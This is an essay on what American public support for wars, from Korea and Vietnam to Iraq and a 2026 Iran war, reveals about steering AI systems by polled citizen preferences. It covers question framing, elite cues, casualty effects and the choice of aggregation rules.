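# What public support for wars shows about steering AI by citizens' preferences

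## What do war polls measure, and what does it mean to steer AI by citizens' preferences?

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act according to human intentions and values. Under some proposals, developers would collect citizens' stated preferences through surveys, votes or choices between possible answers, then combine the responses and have the AI follow the result. War is a useful test of this idea because pollsters have asked citizens about wars for roughly ninety years, the stakes are high, and in several cases it later became clear whether the public had its facts right.

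Suppose that in March 2003 the United States government had an AI adviser with orders to follow the majority. In a speech on 17 March, President George W. Bush gave Saddam Hussein, the ruler of Iraq, 48 hours to leave the country or face war. The polling firm Gallup (2003) interviewed 776 adults in the hour and a half after the speech and found 66% in favour of Bush's decision and 30% against. On those figures the AI would have advised war. But Gallup also asked the supporters for their reasons. Only 44% of the public thought war was the best thing to do, while another 21% were not sure that it was and backed the decision because Bush was president. About a third of the support behind the AI's advice would therefore have come from people deferring to the president's own judgment.

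A week later, with the war under way, a poll by PIPA, a research group on public attitudes, put support at 75% (*Americans on the Iraq War and the Future of the U.N*, 2003). Again, 21 of those points came from people who were standing by the president, and these respondents said outright that they disagreed with the decision.

Mistaken beliefs also lay behind majority support for the war. According to Pew Research Center's *A Look Back at How Fear and False Beliefs Bolstered U.S. Public* (2023), 66% of Americans falsely believed in October 2002 that Hussein had helped the terrorists of 11 September 2001, and 57% still believed it a month before the invasion. In early 2002, 83% had said that Iraqi help for the attackers would be a very important reason to use force, though these figures do not prove that the belief caused the support.

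American military actions commonly start with majority support, as Iraq did. Gallup's *U.S. Support for Syria Strikes Rates Low in Historical Context* (2017) lists the first approval reading for twelve of them, from Grenada in 1983 to Syria in 2017. Approval exceeded disapproval in all twelve and passed 50% in ten, ranging from 47% for Libya in 2011 to 90% for Afghanistan in 2001. Gallup took these readings after the action had begun, so respondents were judging a decision their government had already made. Presidents may also avoid actions they expect to be unpopular, so the list is not evidence that Americans would back every possible war.

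The Iran War of 2026 broke the pattern. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, and within days pollsters had published very different numbers. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) reviews the surveys, including a Fox News poll that found an even split and a CNN poll that found 41% approving and 60% disapproving. *Just 1 in 4 Americans Supports US Strikes on Iran* (Lange, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same weekend that found 27% approving, 43% disapproving and 29% unsure. An AI instructed to follow the majority would have opposed the war based on the CNN poll, but would have had no majority to follow in the other two.

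### What a war poll records

An *expressed preference* is what a person says they want when asked in a poll, a vote or a comparison of answers. A woman who told Gallup's interviewer that she approved of the ultimatum expressed a preference, even if a month of reading about Iraq might have changed her mind. *War support* is the share of people who approve of a military action in answer to a particular question at a particular time, such as the 66% recorded on 17 March 2003, so no war has a single level of support.

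One reason is the *framing effect*, a change in answers caused by how a question or issue is described. Pew Research Center's *Public Struggles with Possible War in Iraq* (2003) reports that in January 2003, 68% of one group of respondents favoured military action to end Hussein's rule, but only 43% of another group did when the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Part of that drop may reflect consistent preferences, since a person can favour a war with few casualties and oppose one with many. Ramsay and Gallagher observe that in the Iran polls, the word "war" drew less support than "military action" or "military strikes" for the same events. That difference is harder to reconcile with consistent preferences.

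An *elite cue* is a position taken by a politician or other prominent figure that people use to form their own view. The 21% who doubted the case for invading Iraq but followed Bush anyway were acting on one. A *rally effect* is a sudden, brief rise in approval of a leader at the start of a war or crisis. Bush's approval rating, for example, rose 39 points to 90% after the attacks of 11 September. Pollsters sometimes also use the term for a rise in support for the war itself, as Gallup does for the Iraq war. Support for that war rose from 56% in early February 2003 to 66% on the night of the ultimatum and 76% a day after the fighting began, although the poll questions were not identical.

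People may not already hold an opinion for a poll to measure. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued that most people are in two minds about most political issues and answer from whatever considerations come to mind at that moment, rather than from views as specific as the pollsters' questions. If so, people polled on the night of a presidential address answer from the considerations it has just given them. Their answers are sincere, but a poor guide to what they will say months later.

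### Whose views, found out how, and combined by what rule

Identifying "the majority" requires choices that Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) sorts into three kinds. *Standing* is the choice of whose preferences count. *Measurement* is the choice of how to find out each person's preference, including how to word the question and when to ask it. *Aggregation* is the choice of a rule for combining those preferences into one collective answer.

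Standing is easy to overlook because pollsters decide it by habit. Gallup interviewed American adults in 2003, and Quinnipiac's polls on Iran covered only registered voters. Neither polled the people who lived where the bombs would fall. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its occupants. The car may go faster and pollute more because people outside it have no say. Elections also leave out children, though about a quarter of humanity is under 15.

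Even when designers have decided whose preferences count, the result depends on how they measure them. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. An AI that watches her will learn to speed, while an AI that gives her a questionnaire will learn to save fuel, and designers could defend either as her real preference. Measurements can also vary widely. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount the future, in which the annual rates ran from minus 6%, which makes a later gain worth more than a present one, to infinity, which makes it worth nothing. Some theorists propose measuring an *idealised preference* instead, meaning what a person would want with better information, more reflection or fewer biases. Baum is sceptical, because designers would still have to choose the method of idealising, such as solitary thought or group discussion, and because careful reflection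 has led some philosophers to conclusions that most people find appalling.

Aggregation looks like the mechanical part, and with two options it nearly is. With three, the rule can decide the outcome. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three unnamed options. Call the options an air strike, sanctions and talks:

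| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Strike | Sanctions | Talks |
| 4 | Strike | Talks | Sanctions |
| 9 | Sanctions | Talks | Strike |
| 4 | Talks | Strike | Sanctions |
| 2 | Talks | Sanctions | Strike |

Under instant run-off, the option with the fewest first choices drops out and its supporters move to their next choice. Talks drop out first, and the strike then beats sanctions 12 to 11. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and talks win with 25 points against 24 for sanctions and 20 for the strike. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. The strike beats sanctions 12 to 11, sanctions beat talks 13 to 10, and talks beat the strike 15 to 8. Because these results form a cycle, the rule discards the narrowest victory, the strike's over sanctions, and sanctions come first. Each rule therefore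 produces a different winner from the same 23 people's opinions. War polls mostly avoid this problem by naming one action and asking whether people approve of it, but then the pollster, or the government that picked the action, has chosen which option people consider.

Baum argues that the public cannot settle questions of standing, measurement and aggregation at the outset. Those decisions determine what the collective view is, so using the collective view to make them is circular. A later vote can widen the electorate, but the existing electorate casts it, as when men in the United States voted to give women the vote. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a study of how interested parties could rig such systems, calls this the "democratic imposition problem", a term from the researcher Mahendra Prasad, because even a democratic procedure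 has to start with values that someone imposed. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue similarly that adding up people's views moves the moral choices elsewhere, often where they are hard to see.

The argument gives reason to doubt a developer who claims to have put none of their own values into a system because it follows everyone's. It does not show that consulting the public is pointless, since every democracy began with the same problem.

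### Where preferences can enter an AI system

Today, people's preferences most often shape AI through training. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and adjust the model towards the kind of answer people prefer. Conitzer and colleagues note that researchers have recruited many of these judges through online work platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, so whoever takes the job gets a say. If the judges disagree, the training combines their choices by a rule that perhaps nobody chose deliberately.

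Developers can also train a model to follow written principles, sometimes called a constitution. The public could help draft these principles, which might include a rule against helping to plan an attack that the legislature has not authorised. The researchers who introduced this method in 2022 wrote their first list themselves, in a process they called fairly ad hoc.

A system might instead consult people while it runs, by holding votes on particular questions or by observing what they do. This method is the most like a war poll. If such a system had asked Americans about Iraq on the night of 17 March 2003, it would have recorded what they thought that night. Training comparisons and written principles are older by the time anyone relies on them, which protects them from the mood of a particular week but also means they do not account for that week's news.

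The public can also decide whether and how to build the system at all. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) put this decision first in their map of AI development, before the choices of data, labels, model design and training objectives. They allow that the answer may be to use no AI. Parliament could vote, for example, on whether the armed forces may have an AI adviser. Bachmann and colleagues also want democratic decisions about how much weight each group receives at each stage, perhaps made by a council with expert advice, though someone would still have to choose the council.

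### Legitimacy and good decisions

People who favour steering AI by public preferences often appeal to fairness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed in 2004 that a very powerful AI should act on an extrapolation of what humanity wants, wrote that its programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel looks for an approach that "avoids a situation in which some people simply impose their views on others". Baum suspects a less noble motive as well, that some designers leave ethical questions to society because they would rather not wrestle with them.

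Conitzer and colleagues hope that public input will make AI systems fairer and more widely accepted, and also more accurate on questions of fact, because "having input from diverse people makes it less likely that something important is missed". But the American public was badly wrong about Iraq's nuclear weapons. In October 2002, Pew Research Center found that 65% of Americans thought Hussein was close to having them and another 14% volunteered that he already did.

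These reasons concern two separate questions: whether following the public is legitimate, meaning that it gives a decision a rightful claim on people who disagree with it, and whether it leads to good decisions. As Baum notes, claiming that crowds choose well requires a standard that does not come from the crowd, and the argument from fairness was meant to avoid needing one. Gabriel makes a related point about learning values from people's existing choices or beliefs, which could be mistaken.

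The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that a decision can have a respectable claim to legitimacy and still rest on a false premise. Most Americans supported the invasion and Congress authorised it, but the weapons used to justify it did not exist. The war led to the deaths of more than 4,000 American service members and hundreds of thousands of Iraqis. By 2019, 62% of Americans said it had not been worth fighting. That figure also comes from a poll, so it cannot serve as an independent standard for judging the decision, and the missing weapons are better evidence. An AI that had refused to go along with the public in 2003 might have been right about Iraq, but it would have had no mandate to overrule anyone.

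A majority in a poll also doesn't settle the question of legitimacy. Ramsay and Gallagher report that at the start of the Iran War, CNN asked whether President Donald Trump should need Congress's approval for any further military action. Sixty-two percent said yes and 23% said no. An AI built to follow citizens' preferences would have found from that question that most of them wanted their elected representatives to have a say in the decision.

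## How do people come to support or oppose a war?

Some Americans doubted the case for invading Iraq but supported the invasion because Bush was president, leaving the judgment to him. Political scientists disagree about how typical they were. Some think citizens weigh a war's losses against what it might achieve. Others think most people know too little about any war to do this and instead adopt the views of politicians they trust. Falling support alone can't settle the disagreement, because it could look the same whether people are reacting to soldiers' deaths or to what senators say about those deaths.

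### Support and the number of casualties

The political scientist John Mueller started the modern debate with a simple pattern. Mueller (1971), in *Trends in Popular Support for the Wars in Korea and Vietnam*, gathered polls that had asked Americans whether it was right or a mistake to enter each war. He set the results against the number of American casualties, wounded as well as dead, at the time of each poll. Support fell with the logarithm of casualties, a quantity that goes up by one each time the number of casualties grows tenfold. Janda, in *Mueller*, a teaching page that reprints part of the article, gives the equation for Vietnam as

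Support (%) = 121.68 − 15.76 × log₁₀(casualties)

and the equation for Korea as

Support (%) = 114.46 − 14.89 × log₁₀(casualties)

Putting in round numbers gives these levels of support:

| American casualties | Vietnam | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 55% |
| 100,000 | 43% | 40% |

In the Vietnam equation, the 900 casualties that bring the total from 100 to 1,000 lower support by about 16 points. The next 9,000, which bring the total to 10,000, lower it by about the same amount. After that, another 900 lower it by only about 0.6 of a point. The equation doesn't work at the very start of a war, because it gives support of more than 100% when there are fewer than 24 casualties.

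In Mueller's analysis of the Korean War, support was 15 points higher in polls by one organisation, whose question mentioned stopping "the Communist invasion". That wording raised support about as much as a tenfold increase in casualties lowered it.

Mueller explains the curve by arguing that people with misgivings about a war abandon it early, after fairly small losses. The remaining supporters are harder to shift, so it takes far more deaths to lose each additional one.

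The equations fit well, accounting for 90% of the variation in support across 22 Vietnam polls and 83% across 25 Korean ones. But total casualties and the length of a war can only increase, and Mueller acknowledged that anything that rose steadily during the fighting would fit reasonably well. The better evidence for casualties comes from comparing the two wars. American losses in Korea came mostly at the beginning, while in Vietnam they built up slowly. The two declines in support look different when plotted against time but nearly coincide when plotted against the logarithm of casualties.

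The pattern is based on only two wars and fits others poorly. In a 2005 passage quoted by the economics site Econlib, Mueller pointed out that over half of Americans called the Iraq war a mistake when about 1,500 soldiers had died in combat. Vietnam reached the same level at the time of the Tet Offensive, a surprise communist attack in early 1968, when nearly 20,000 had died. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Iraq war support fell so fast*, Mueller attributed the difference to weaker public commitment to the cause in Iraq. That may be right, but this explanation depends on how much people think a war is worth, which the equation leaves out.

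Applied to the Second World War, the Vietnam equation would put support at 32% after half a million casualties. Yet the polling blog Mystery Pollster (2006) reports that surveys from the time showed no drop in support around the Battle of the Bulge, the bloody German counter-attack of winter 1944–45. Mueller's 1973 book, quoted in the blog post *John Mueller's "War, Presidents and Public Opinion"* (2007), notes that in early 1944 only 14% of Americans expected that they would later see entering the war as a mistake. Even then, more than 20% would have accepted a peace that left Hitler in possession of France.

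Losses may still matter. Karol and Miguel compared George W. Bush's results in each state in 2000 and 2004, and found that he did worse in 2004, relative to 2000, in states with more Iraq casualties. They estimated that without the roughly 10,000 Americans killed or wounded by election day, Bush would have won nearly 2% more of the national vote. Since they compared states at the same election, the length of the war can't explain the result. But a vote against Bush isn't the same as opposition to the war, and states with heavy losses may have differed in other ways.

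If Mueller is right, a poll answer reflects a fairly settled preference that holds up to some number of casualties. One way to read the Vietnam equation is that about 16% of the public will stop supporting a war as casualties rise from 100 to 1,000, and another 16% as they rise from 1,000 to 10,000. Someone who says yes in the first week means it, but only for the number of casualties so far. A government also can't tell from the answer what people want it to do next because, as Mueller noted, a person can think a war was a mistake and still want to escalate it, or think it was right and now want to leave.

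### Whether people expect to win

The political scientists Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler agree that people weigh the deaths a war causes, but argue that the number they will accept depends on whether they think the war is right and whether they expect it to succeed. To measure that number, they asked Americans whether they would support continued military action in Iraq if it led to a given number of American deaths, and varied the figure. If a person says yes at the lower figures and no at the higher ones, their answers show roughly how many deaths they would accept, which the researchers call casualty tolerance.

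Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler found that expecting success was the key predictor of whether people would tolerate casualties. Believing that the war had been right mattered more for how they voted in 2004. The effect of each belief also depended on the other. That makes sense, since someone who thinks a war is just but hopeless has little reason to accept more deaths.

Vietnam offers some support for this. The History News Network reports that before the Tet Offensive, when more than 10,000 Americans had died, clear majorities in polls still favored continuing or escalating the war. News coverage then portrayed Tet as a major defeat, and Gelpi and Feaver calculate that the effect of casualties on support tripled. The share of Americans who named casualties as the most disturbing feature of the war rose from 31% in mid-1967 to 44% within a month of the offensive.

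Early in the Iraq war, Americans became more accepting of their country's casualties even as the number grew. ABC News and the Washington Post polled Americans on whether the number of American casualties so far was acceptable, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to the American Political Process* lists the results. On 27 March 2003, a week into the invasion, 58% said yes. By 9 April, the day Baghdad fell, 66% did. In late October, with Hussein's government gone and American soldiers still dying, only 35% did. Mueller's equation can account for this fall but not for the earlier rise.

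Critics have attacked both the method and the direction of cause and effect. In the exchange *Casualties and Polls*, the political scientist Louis Klarevas objected that Gelpi and colleagues had artificially divided casualties in Iraq into three measures, one for each phase of the war they had identified. This matters because researchers who choose the break points can make the effect of casualties look stronger in one period and weaker in another.

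Adam Berinsky and James Druckman raised the possibility that people say they expect to win a war because they support it, rather than the other way around. A Bush voter who has already decided to back the war will tend to give an optimistic answer when an interviewer asks how it is going. A single survey can't distinguish between the two explanations, because supporters would be more optimistic in either case.

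An experiment by Boettcher and Cobb, described in *Uplifting Manhood to Wonderful Heights* (Althaus, Swigger and colleagues, 2014), suggests that beliefs about success are easy to change. People read reports of a battle and thought it had gone worse when a report mentioned only American deaths. When the report also gave the number of enemy dead, they were more likely to see the battle as a success. The experiment doesn't show that this change in belief alters support for the war.

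Whether Berinsky and Druckman's objection is right affects how an adviser could use a poll. If Gelpi and colleagues are right, each answer combines a value, such as how many lives a goal is worth, with a forecast of whether the goal will be reached. An adviser could then keep the value and correct the forecast. But if people's optimism about success only justifies a view they already hold, a better forecast would change few minds.

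### What comes to mind when the interviewer calls

Both of these accounts assume that people have a view about the war before anyone asks. In John Zaller's "receive, accept, sample" model, named after its steps, people often have no such view. The model is a fuller version of an idea he had worked on with Stanley Feldman, that survey answers depend on whatever comes to mind.

A person first has to *receive* a message, which means coming across it and understanding it. People who follow politics closely receive many more messages than people who don't. The person then *accepts* or rejects the message. People tend to reject claims that clash with their values or party, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. The messages they accept become reasons for leaning one way or the other, which Zaller calls considerations. When an interviewer asks a question, the person *samples* from the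 considerations on their mind at that moment and answers according to the balance.

Ruth is an imaginary Republican voter in March 2003. She hears a senator call the coming war a grab for oil, and dismisses the claim because she knows he is a Democrat. She might have believed him if she hadn't known his party. She misses a long newspaper article about the weapons inspections. By the time a pollster rings, she has two reasons to favour the war: Hussein is a tyrant, and the president thinks Iraq is dangerous. She also has three reasons to oppose it: the cost, the opposition of allies such as France, and a nephew in the army.

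A pollster calls Ruth on Monday, just after a presidential address. She thinks of Hussein's cruelty, the president's warning and her nephew, and says she supports the war. On Thursday her nephew phones to talk about his deployment. When a second pollster calls that evening, Ruth thinks of her nephew, the expense and Hussein's cruelty, and says she opposes the war. She learned no new facts about Iraq between the two polls, and both answers are sincere.

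Three of Ruth's five considerations can come to mind in ten combinations, and three of those include both reasons for war. If all ten were equally likely, she would say yes 30% of the time. A poll of a thousand people like her would find about 30% support, because the random variation would mostly cancel out. A televised speech that reminded all of them at once of both reasons for war would push support towards 100% without persuading anyone of anything new.

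The model also explains why the people who change their minds are often those who pay moderate attention to politics. The chance that a message changes someone's view is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once received. In an invented example, an inattentive person has a 10% chance of hearing an argument and a 90% chance of believing it if they do, so the chance of persuading them is 9%. A very attentive opponent has a 90% chance of hearing it but only a 20% chance of believing it, which gives 18%. Someone who pays moderate attention has chances of 50% and 60%, which gives 30%.

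*Priming Patriots*, a study of war news on the front page of the New York Times since 1950, found no consistent sign that good news raised public support for wars and bad news lowered it, as models of this kind predict. Support seemed instead to respond to reminders that the country was in a conflict, whatever the tone of the news. This counts against the first two steps, receiving and accepting, as an explanation of national trends. It counts less against sampling, because a reminder can bring different considerations to mind without adding new ones.

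On Zaller's account, neither Ruth's yes on Monday nor her no on Thursday expresses a settled preference. Interviewing ten thousand people instead of one thousand wouldn't help, because the larger sample would have heard the same speech. Asking the same people again at different times would better measure the balance of their considerations.

### Taking sides with politicians

Zaller's model predicts that when politicians are united behind a war, people who follow the news closely will support it more than people who don't, whatever their party, because nearly every message they receive is in favour. When politicians are divided, the model predicts that the best-informed citizens will also be the most divided, because each side hears and accepts its own leaders' arguments.

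Berinsky (2009), in *In Time of War*, tested this with American surveys from the Second World War. The surveys included factual questions, such as which country controlled Gibraltar, that made it possible to rank respondents by how much they knew. Berinsky then estimated how likely supporters and opponents of President Franklin Roosevelt were to take various positions, at the lowest and highest levels of knowledge:

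| Position and date | Roosevelt supporters, least to best informed | Roosevelt opponents, least to best informed |
|---|---|---|
| Help England win, even at the risk of war (January 1941) | 31% to 73% | 35% to 44% |
| Reject a peace that lets Germany keep its conquests (June 1941) | 52% to 76% | 56% to 47% |
| Use the navy to guard supply ships to Britain (June 1941) | 44% to 67% | 26% to 24% |
| Take an active part in world affairs after the war (June 1942) | 59% to 97% | 67% to 89% |
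| Join an international organisation with a court and police force (March 1943) | 25% to 80% | 23% to 72% |

In 1941, while politicians were still arguing about the war, better-informed supporters of Roosevelt favored intervention much more than less-informed ones did. Berinsky found no statistically significant link between knowledge and support for intervention among Roosevelt's opponents. If facts about the war had driven opinion, the best-informed people on both sides should have moved closer together, since they knew much the same facts. By 1942 and 1943, leaders of both parties backed the war effort, and well-informed people on both sides had largely converged.

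The comparison has a weakness because the questions changed between 1941 and 1943, and it is easier to agree on joining an international organisation after a war than on risking war. Japan had also attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Berinsky argues that the attack did not significantly change public opinion, because support for intervention had already risen as political leaders made the case for it. But the attack helped unite those leaders, so an event can have a large effect on the public by changing what politicians say. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare raise the possibility that casualties and costs work the same way, by turning politicians against a war first.

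Berinsky also argues that people lack the facts to weigh a war's costs and benefits for themselves. *Assuming the Costs of War* (Berinsky 2007), as summarised by the political science site Good Authority, concludes that in wartime most people know little about even the basic facts of the conflict, and that elite cues influence them strongly. A survey in early 2008 supports the point about knowledge. *Awareness of Iraq War Fatalities Plummets* (Heimlich 2008) reports that only 28% of American adults could give the approximate number of American troops killed in Iraq, then close to 4,000. But 54% had known the figure in August 2007, as had about half of the public in earlier polls going back to 2004.

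News coverage may be partly responsible. Althaus and colleagues examined 1,977 New York Times stories from a sample of 125 days across five wars, from the First World War to Iraq. The stories rarely mentioned casualties, and often played them down when they did. This is a problem for Mueller's account, which depends on the public learning about casualties as they mount.

In the summer of 2004, Berinsky asked Americans to estimate how many of their soldiers had died in Iraq, then told some of them the true number, around 900. Learning it made no significant difference to their support for the war. If people were weighing the deaths against the war's benefits, those who had guessed too low should have become less supportive when they learned the true number.

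That is good evidence that the national death toll does not drive support, but weaker evidence that deaths don't matter. People can react to a funeral in their town or a photograph in the local paper without knowing the national figure, which would explain how casualties could reduce Bush's vote state by state while a statistic in a survey had no effect on support. A supporter of the war can also see the same number as modest while an opponent finds it appalling.

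Party loyalty divided Americans over Iraq far more than facts did. The political scientist Gary Jacobson, quoted in Good Authority, found that Republicans who did not believe Iraq had weapons of mass destruction supported the war more than Democrats who believed it did. This is hard to explain if people decided whether to support the war by judging the case for it.

It is unclear why Democratic voters came to oppose the war, because Berinsky found no strong and consistent anti-war position among their own leaders as late as the summer of 2004. He argues that these voters opposed the war because Bush supported it. Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino point instead to critics abroad, whose opposition American news organisations reported widely before the invasion. Jacobson thinks Democrats turned against the war because their beliefs about the reasons for it changed, for example after no weapons were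 found. As the post on Good Authority observes, politicians who kept drawing attention to the missing weapons could have shaped those beliefs, and the available evidence can't separate the two explanations.

This flexibility is also a reason for caution about Berinsky's theory. If people can follow a leader, react against one or listen to foreigners, a researcher can find a cue that fits almost any pattern of opinion after the fact. The theory is more convincing where it predicts the pattern in advance, as it does for well-informed people when politicians are divided.

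Even Mueller, who thought casualties had the most influence on public support for a war, found a large group of Americans inclined to follow the president on war policy, at least in the short run. Their poll answers may reflect a fairly stable trust in a leader or party rather than a preference about the war.

### Leaders first, events later

In *Reality Asserts Itself*, the political scientists Matthew Baum and Tim Groeling (2010) try to explain why leaders and events both seem to matter, but at different times. When a war begins, a president knows far more about it than the public does. In early 2003, voters could not inspect Iraqi laboratories, while the White House had intelligence reports and could choose which parts to describe. At that stage, leaders can easily stretch the public's picture of the war, which Baum and Groeling call the "elasticity of reality".

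As the war goes on, people also learn about it from journalists, returning soldiers and the president's opponents. They can then weigh a claim that the war is going well against what they already know. Before the invasion of Iraq, the administration could say that Hussein had dangerous weapons, but this became much harder after American inspectors had searched for more than a year without finding them.

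Baum and Groeling predict that over time a single piece of news and a single speech will both have less effect, although a lasting change in events can eventually regain some influence. Averages behave in the same way. If someone judges a war by the share of reports that are good, and has heard five good reports and five bad ones, one more bad report lowers that share from 50% to 45%. After fifty of each, one more bad report lowers it only to 49.5%, and it would take ten bad reports in a row to lower it to 45%.

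The same reasoning offers another explanation for Mueller's curve. Early casualties may reduce support more than later ones because people have little else to judge the war by, as well as because the most reluctant supporters leave first. Both explanations could be true, and national totals of people for and against the war can't distinguish between them. Following the same individuals through a war would show whether those who kept supporting it were committed from the start or became harder to sway.

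Baum and Groeling tested their argument on Iraq, using news coverage from 2003 to 2007, their own survey and data from more than 200 polls. The evidence is extensive but covers only one war, in which the government's main claim, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, turned out to be false. If inspectors had found the weapons, the public's reliance on the president might have declined more slowly.

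If they are right, the same answer means different things at different points in a war. In the first week, "I support the war" may largely repeat the government's description of it. Three years later, the same words come from someone who has had a chance to see the results. The later answer is better informed and more settled, though it may also be slow to change if the war takes a new course. But a government has to decide whether to invade before anyone can see those results. An AI that consulted the public on that decision would be asking when the government had the most control over what people knew, and could get the better-informed answer only after the war had been fought.

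## How much does measured support change with time and with the wording of the question?

Gallup found that 76% of Americans approved of the Iraq war when it began in March 2003, and 60% nine months later. A fall like that can have several causes. People may have learned new facts, for example that American inspectors were finding no weapons. Their values may have changed, so that they cared more about soldiers' lives, say, and less about removing a dictator. Or the pollster may have changed the wording, the answers on offer or the group of people interviewed. An AI built to follow citizens ought to respond when they learn something or come to care about different things, but it has no reason to respond to a change in how the poll was done. The published percentages look alike in all these cases, so it takes some work to tell them apart.

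### Rallies and hindsight

The biggest jumps in American polling are in approval of presidents, and Ramsay and Gallagher give the usual examples. Jimmy Carter's rating rose 26 points after Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, George H. W. Bush's rose 30 points after the quick victory in the Gulf War of 1991, and George W. Bush's rose 39 points after September 11. The first two gains did not last long enough to get either president re-elected. Carter lost exactly a year after the embassy seizure, and the elder Bush lost 20 months after the Gulf War ended.

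None of these rallies shows that the public endorsed a war. In 1979 and 2001 Americans were reacting to an attack on their people, and in 1991 the fighting was already over. Someone who told a pollster in December 1979 that Carter was doing a good job had not agreed to any particular action against Iran.

Support for military action itself usually falls over time. Gallup has asked again about some American operations weeks or months after they began, and Hogenboom-Jones lists the results in *Approval of Iran War in Historical Context*. Besides the 16-point drop for Iraq, approval fell 18 points for the military presence in Haiti in 1994 and eight points for the action in Libya in 2011. Gallup was updating its own earlier polls, so a change in measurement probably doesn't explain the drops. But pollsters have little reason to ask again about an operation that ended within days, so the pattern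 may hold only for longer ones.

Gallup's question about whether the United States made a mistake by sending troops is the best-known measure of support over longer periods. For Vietnam, the share of Americans who said yes rose from 24% in August 1965 to 61% in May 1971. For Iraq, it rose from 23% in March 2003 to 63% in April 2008. Gallup asks people to answer in view of developments since the troops went in, so someone could say no in 1965 and yes in 1971 without contradicting herself, because she had seen six more years of the war.

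Hindsight also affects how people remember their own views. YouGov, a British polling firm, ran 21 polls in 2003 in which an average of 54% of Britons said it was right to go to war in Iraq. When it asked people in 2015 what they had thought at the time, only 37% said they had believed the war was right. YouGov interviewed different people in the two years, and some of the 2015 respondents had been children during the invasion, so the 17-point gap isn't an exact count of false memories. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain unless many former supporters had forgotten their position or preferred not to admit it. Anyone checking whether an AI had followed the public's wishes would therefore need a record of those wishes made at the time.

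### Support for the Iran War since February 2026

Trump's approval rating did not rise during the Iran War. The New York Times' polling average had it at 41% just before the attack of 28 February and at 39% on 7 April, when the United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire. Tariffs and immigration enforcement were also unpopular in those weeks, so the rating doesn't show the effect of the war alone.

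A poll by Marist is a better test, because Marist had also asked about military action against Iran in January. Between 2 and 4 March, it found 44% in support and 56% opposed. Support had stayed roughly level since January, according to PBS News' *Majority of Americans oppose military action in Iran, new poll finds* (2026). Support could still have risen very briefly and fallen again before the March poll, since an Iranian drone had already killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. Fox News' even split, the highest support in the early polls, came from interviews that began on the day of the attack on Iran.

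Most of the other early polls put support between 40% and 45%. It is safest to track later changes one pollster at a time. *Just one in three Americans backs Iran war* (Erickson and Lange, 2026) describes the Reuters/Ipsos series, and *Six Months into the War with Iran, Opposition Hits a New High* (Navigator Research, 2026) gives Navigator's own results. Ramsay and Gallagher give two more series.

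| Pollster and people interviewed | Subject of the question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, registered voters | Support for the US military action | 40%, early March | 30%, late July |
| Reuters/Ipsos, adults | Support for military strikes | 37%, mid-March | About 33%, late July |
| YouGov, online poll | Support for "attacks on Iran", later "the war with Iran" | 35%, 17 March | 31%, 20 April |
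| Navigator, registered voters | Whether the war has been worth it | 40%, April | 34%, August |

The declines range from four to ten percentage points. In Quinnipiac's polling, the war lost a quarter of its initial support in under five months, whereas the Iraq war lost about a fifth in nine months.

Comparing results from different pollsters can hide a change in support or exaggerate it. Navigator also asked registered voters whether they supported the military action, and 39% did in late August. Comparing that with Quinnipiac's 40% in March would suggest that support had barely changed in six months of war. Comparing Fox News' 50% with Quinnipiac's later 30% would suggest a fall twice as large as the one Quinnipiac measured. But Quinnipiac and Navigator agreed on the direction of change, since each found the war less popular than in any of its own earlier polls.

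Results within a single poll series did not change much, though a White House spokeswoman said in July that Trump would not make decisions based on "fluid opinion polls". Events also gave people ordinary reasons to change their minds. Trump first estimated that the war would last four to five weeks. By the end of July it had lasted five months, 18 American soldiers had died, and gasoline had risen from about $3 a gallon to just over $4. A person could have supported a short war in March and opposed a long one in July without any change in values. But these polls did not follow the same individuals, so they can't show how many people changed their minds for that reason.

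The date of each poll matters because the war has stopped and started. On 17 June, Trump signed an agreement that called for a permanent end to hostilities and opened 60 days of talks (Naharnet, *US and Iran sign deal to end war*, 2026). Gallup's June figure of 34% approval comes from the two weeks before the signing, when the war seemed close to its end. By 11 July, after new fighting, Trump had declared the ceasefire over (Holland and Alashray, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*, 2026). Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November. On 9 November, he called the war "effectively over" in military terms and said the United States was keeping to the status quo (Madhani, *War with Iran 'effectively over'*, 2026). The two countries were still talking and had not reached a final settlement.

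### What happens to people who are unsure

Reuters/Ipsos recorded 27% approval in its first survey, begun on the day of the attack, and 37% in mid-March, but the question had changed. In the first survey people could say they were unsure, and 29% did. From mid-March the pollster asked whether they supported or opposed the strikes. Among those who took a side in the first survey, 27 out of every 70, or 39%, approved, so on that basis support had barely changed, and if anything had fallen. An AI that tracked only the headline figure would have reported a ten-point rise.

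The same problem makes opposition to the war appear to dip and recover in the spring. *Americans Broadly Disapprove of U.S. Military Action in Iran* (Daniller 2026) reports a mid-March Pew Research Center poll in which 59% of Americans said using force was the wrong decision. CBS and YouGov found 51% in mid-April, and ABC News and the Washington Post found 61% at the end of that month. The polls differ mostly because 19% of the CBS sample gave no opinion, compared with about 3% of the other two. Among people who gave an opinion, the share calling the war wrong was 61% in the Pew poll and 63% in both later polls.

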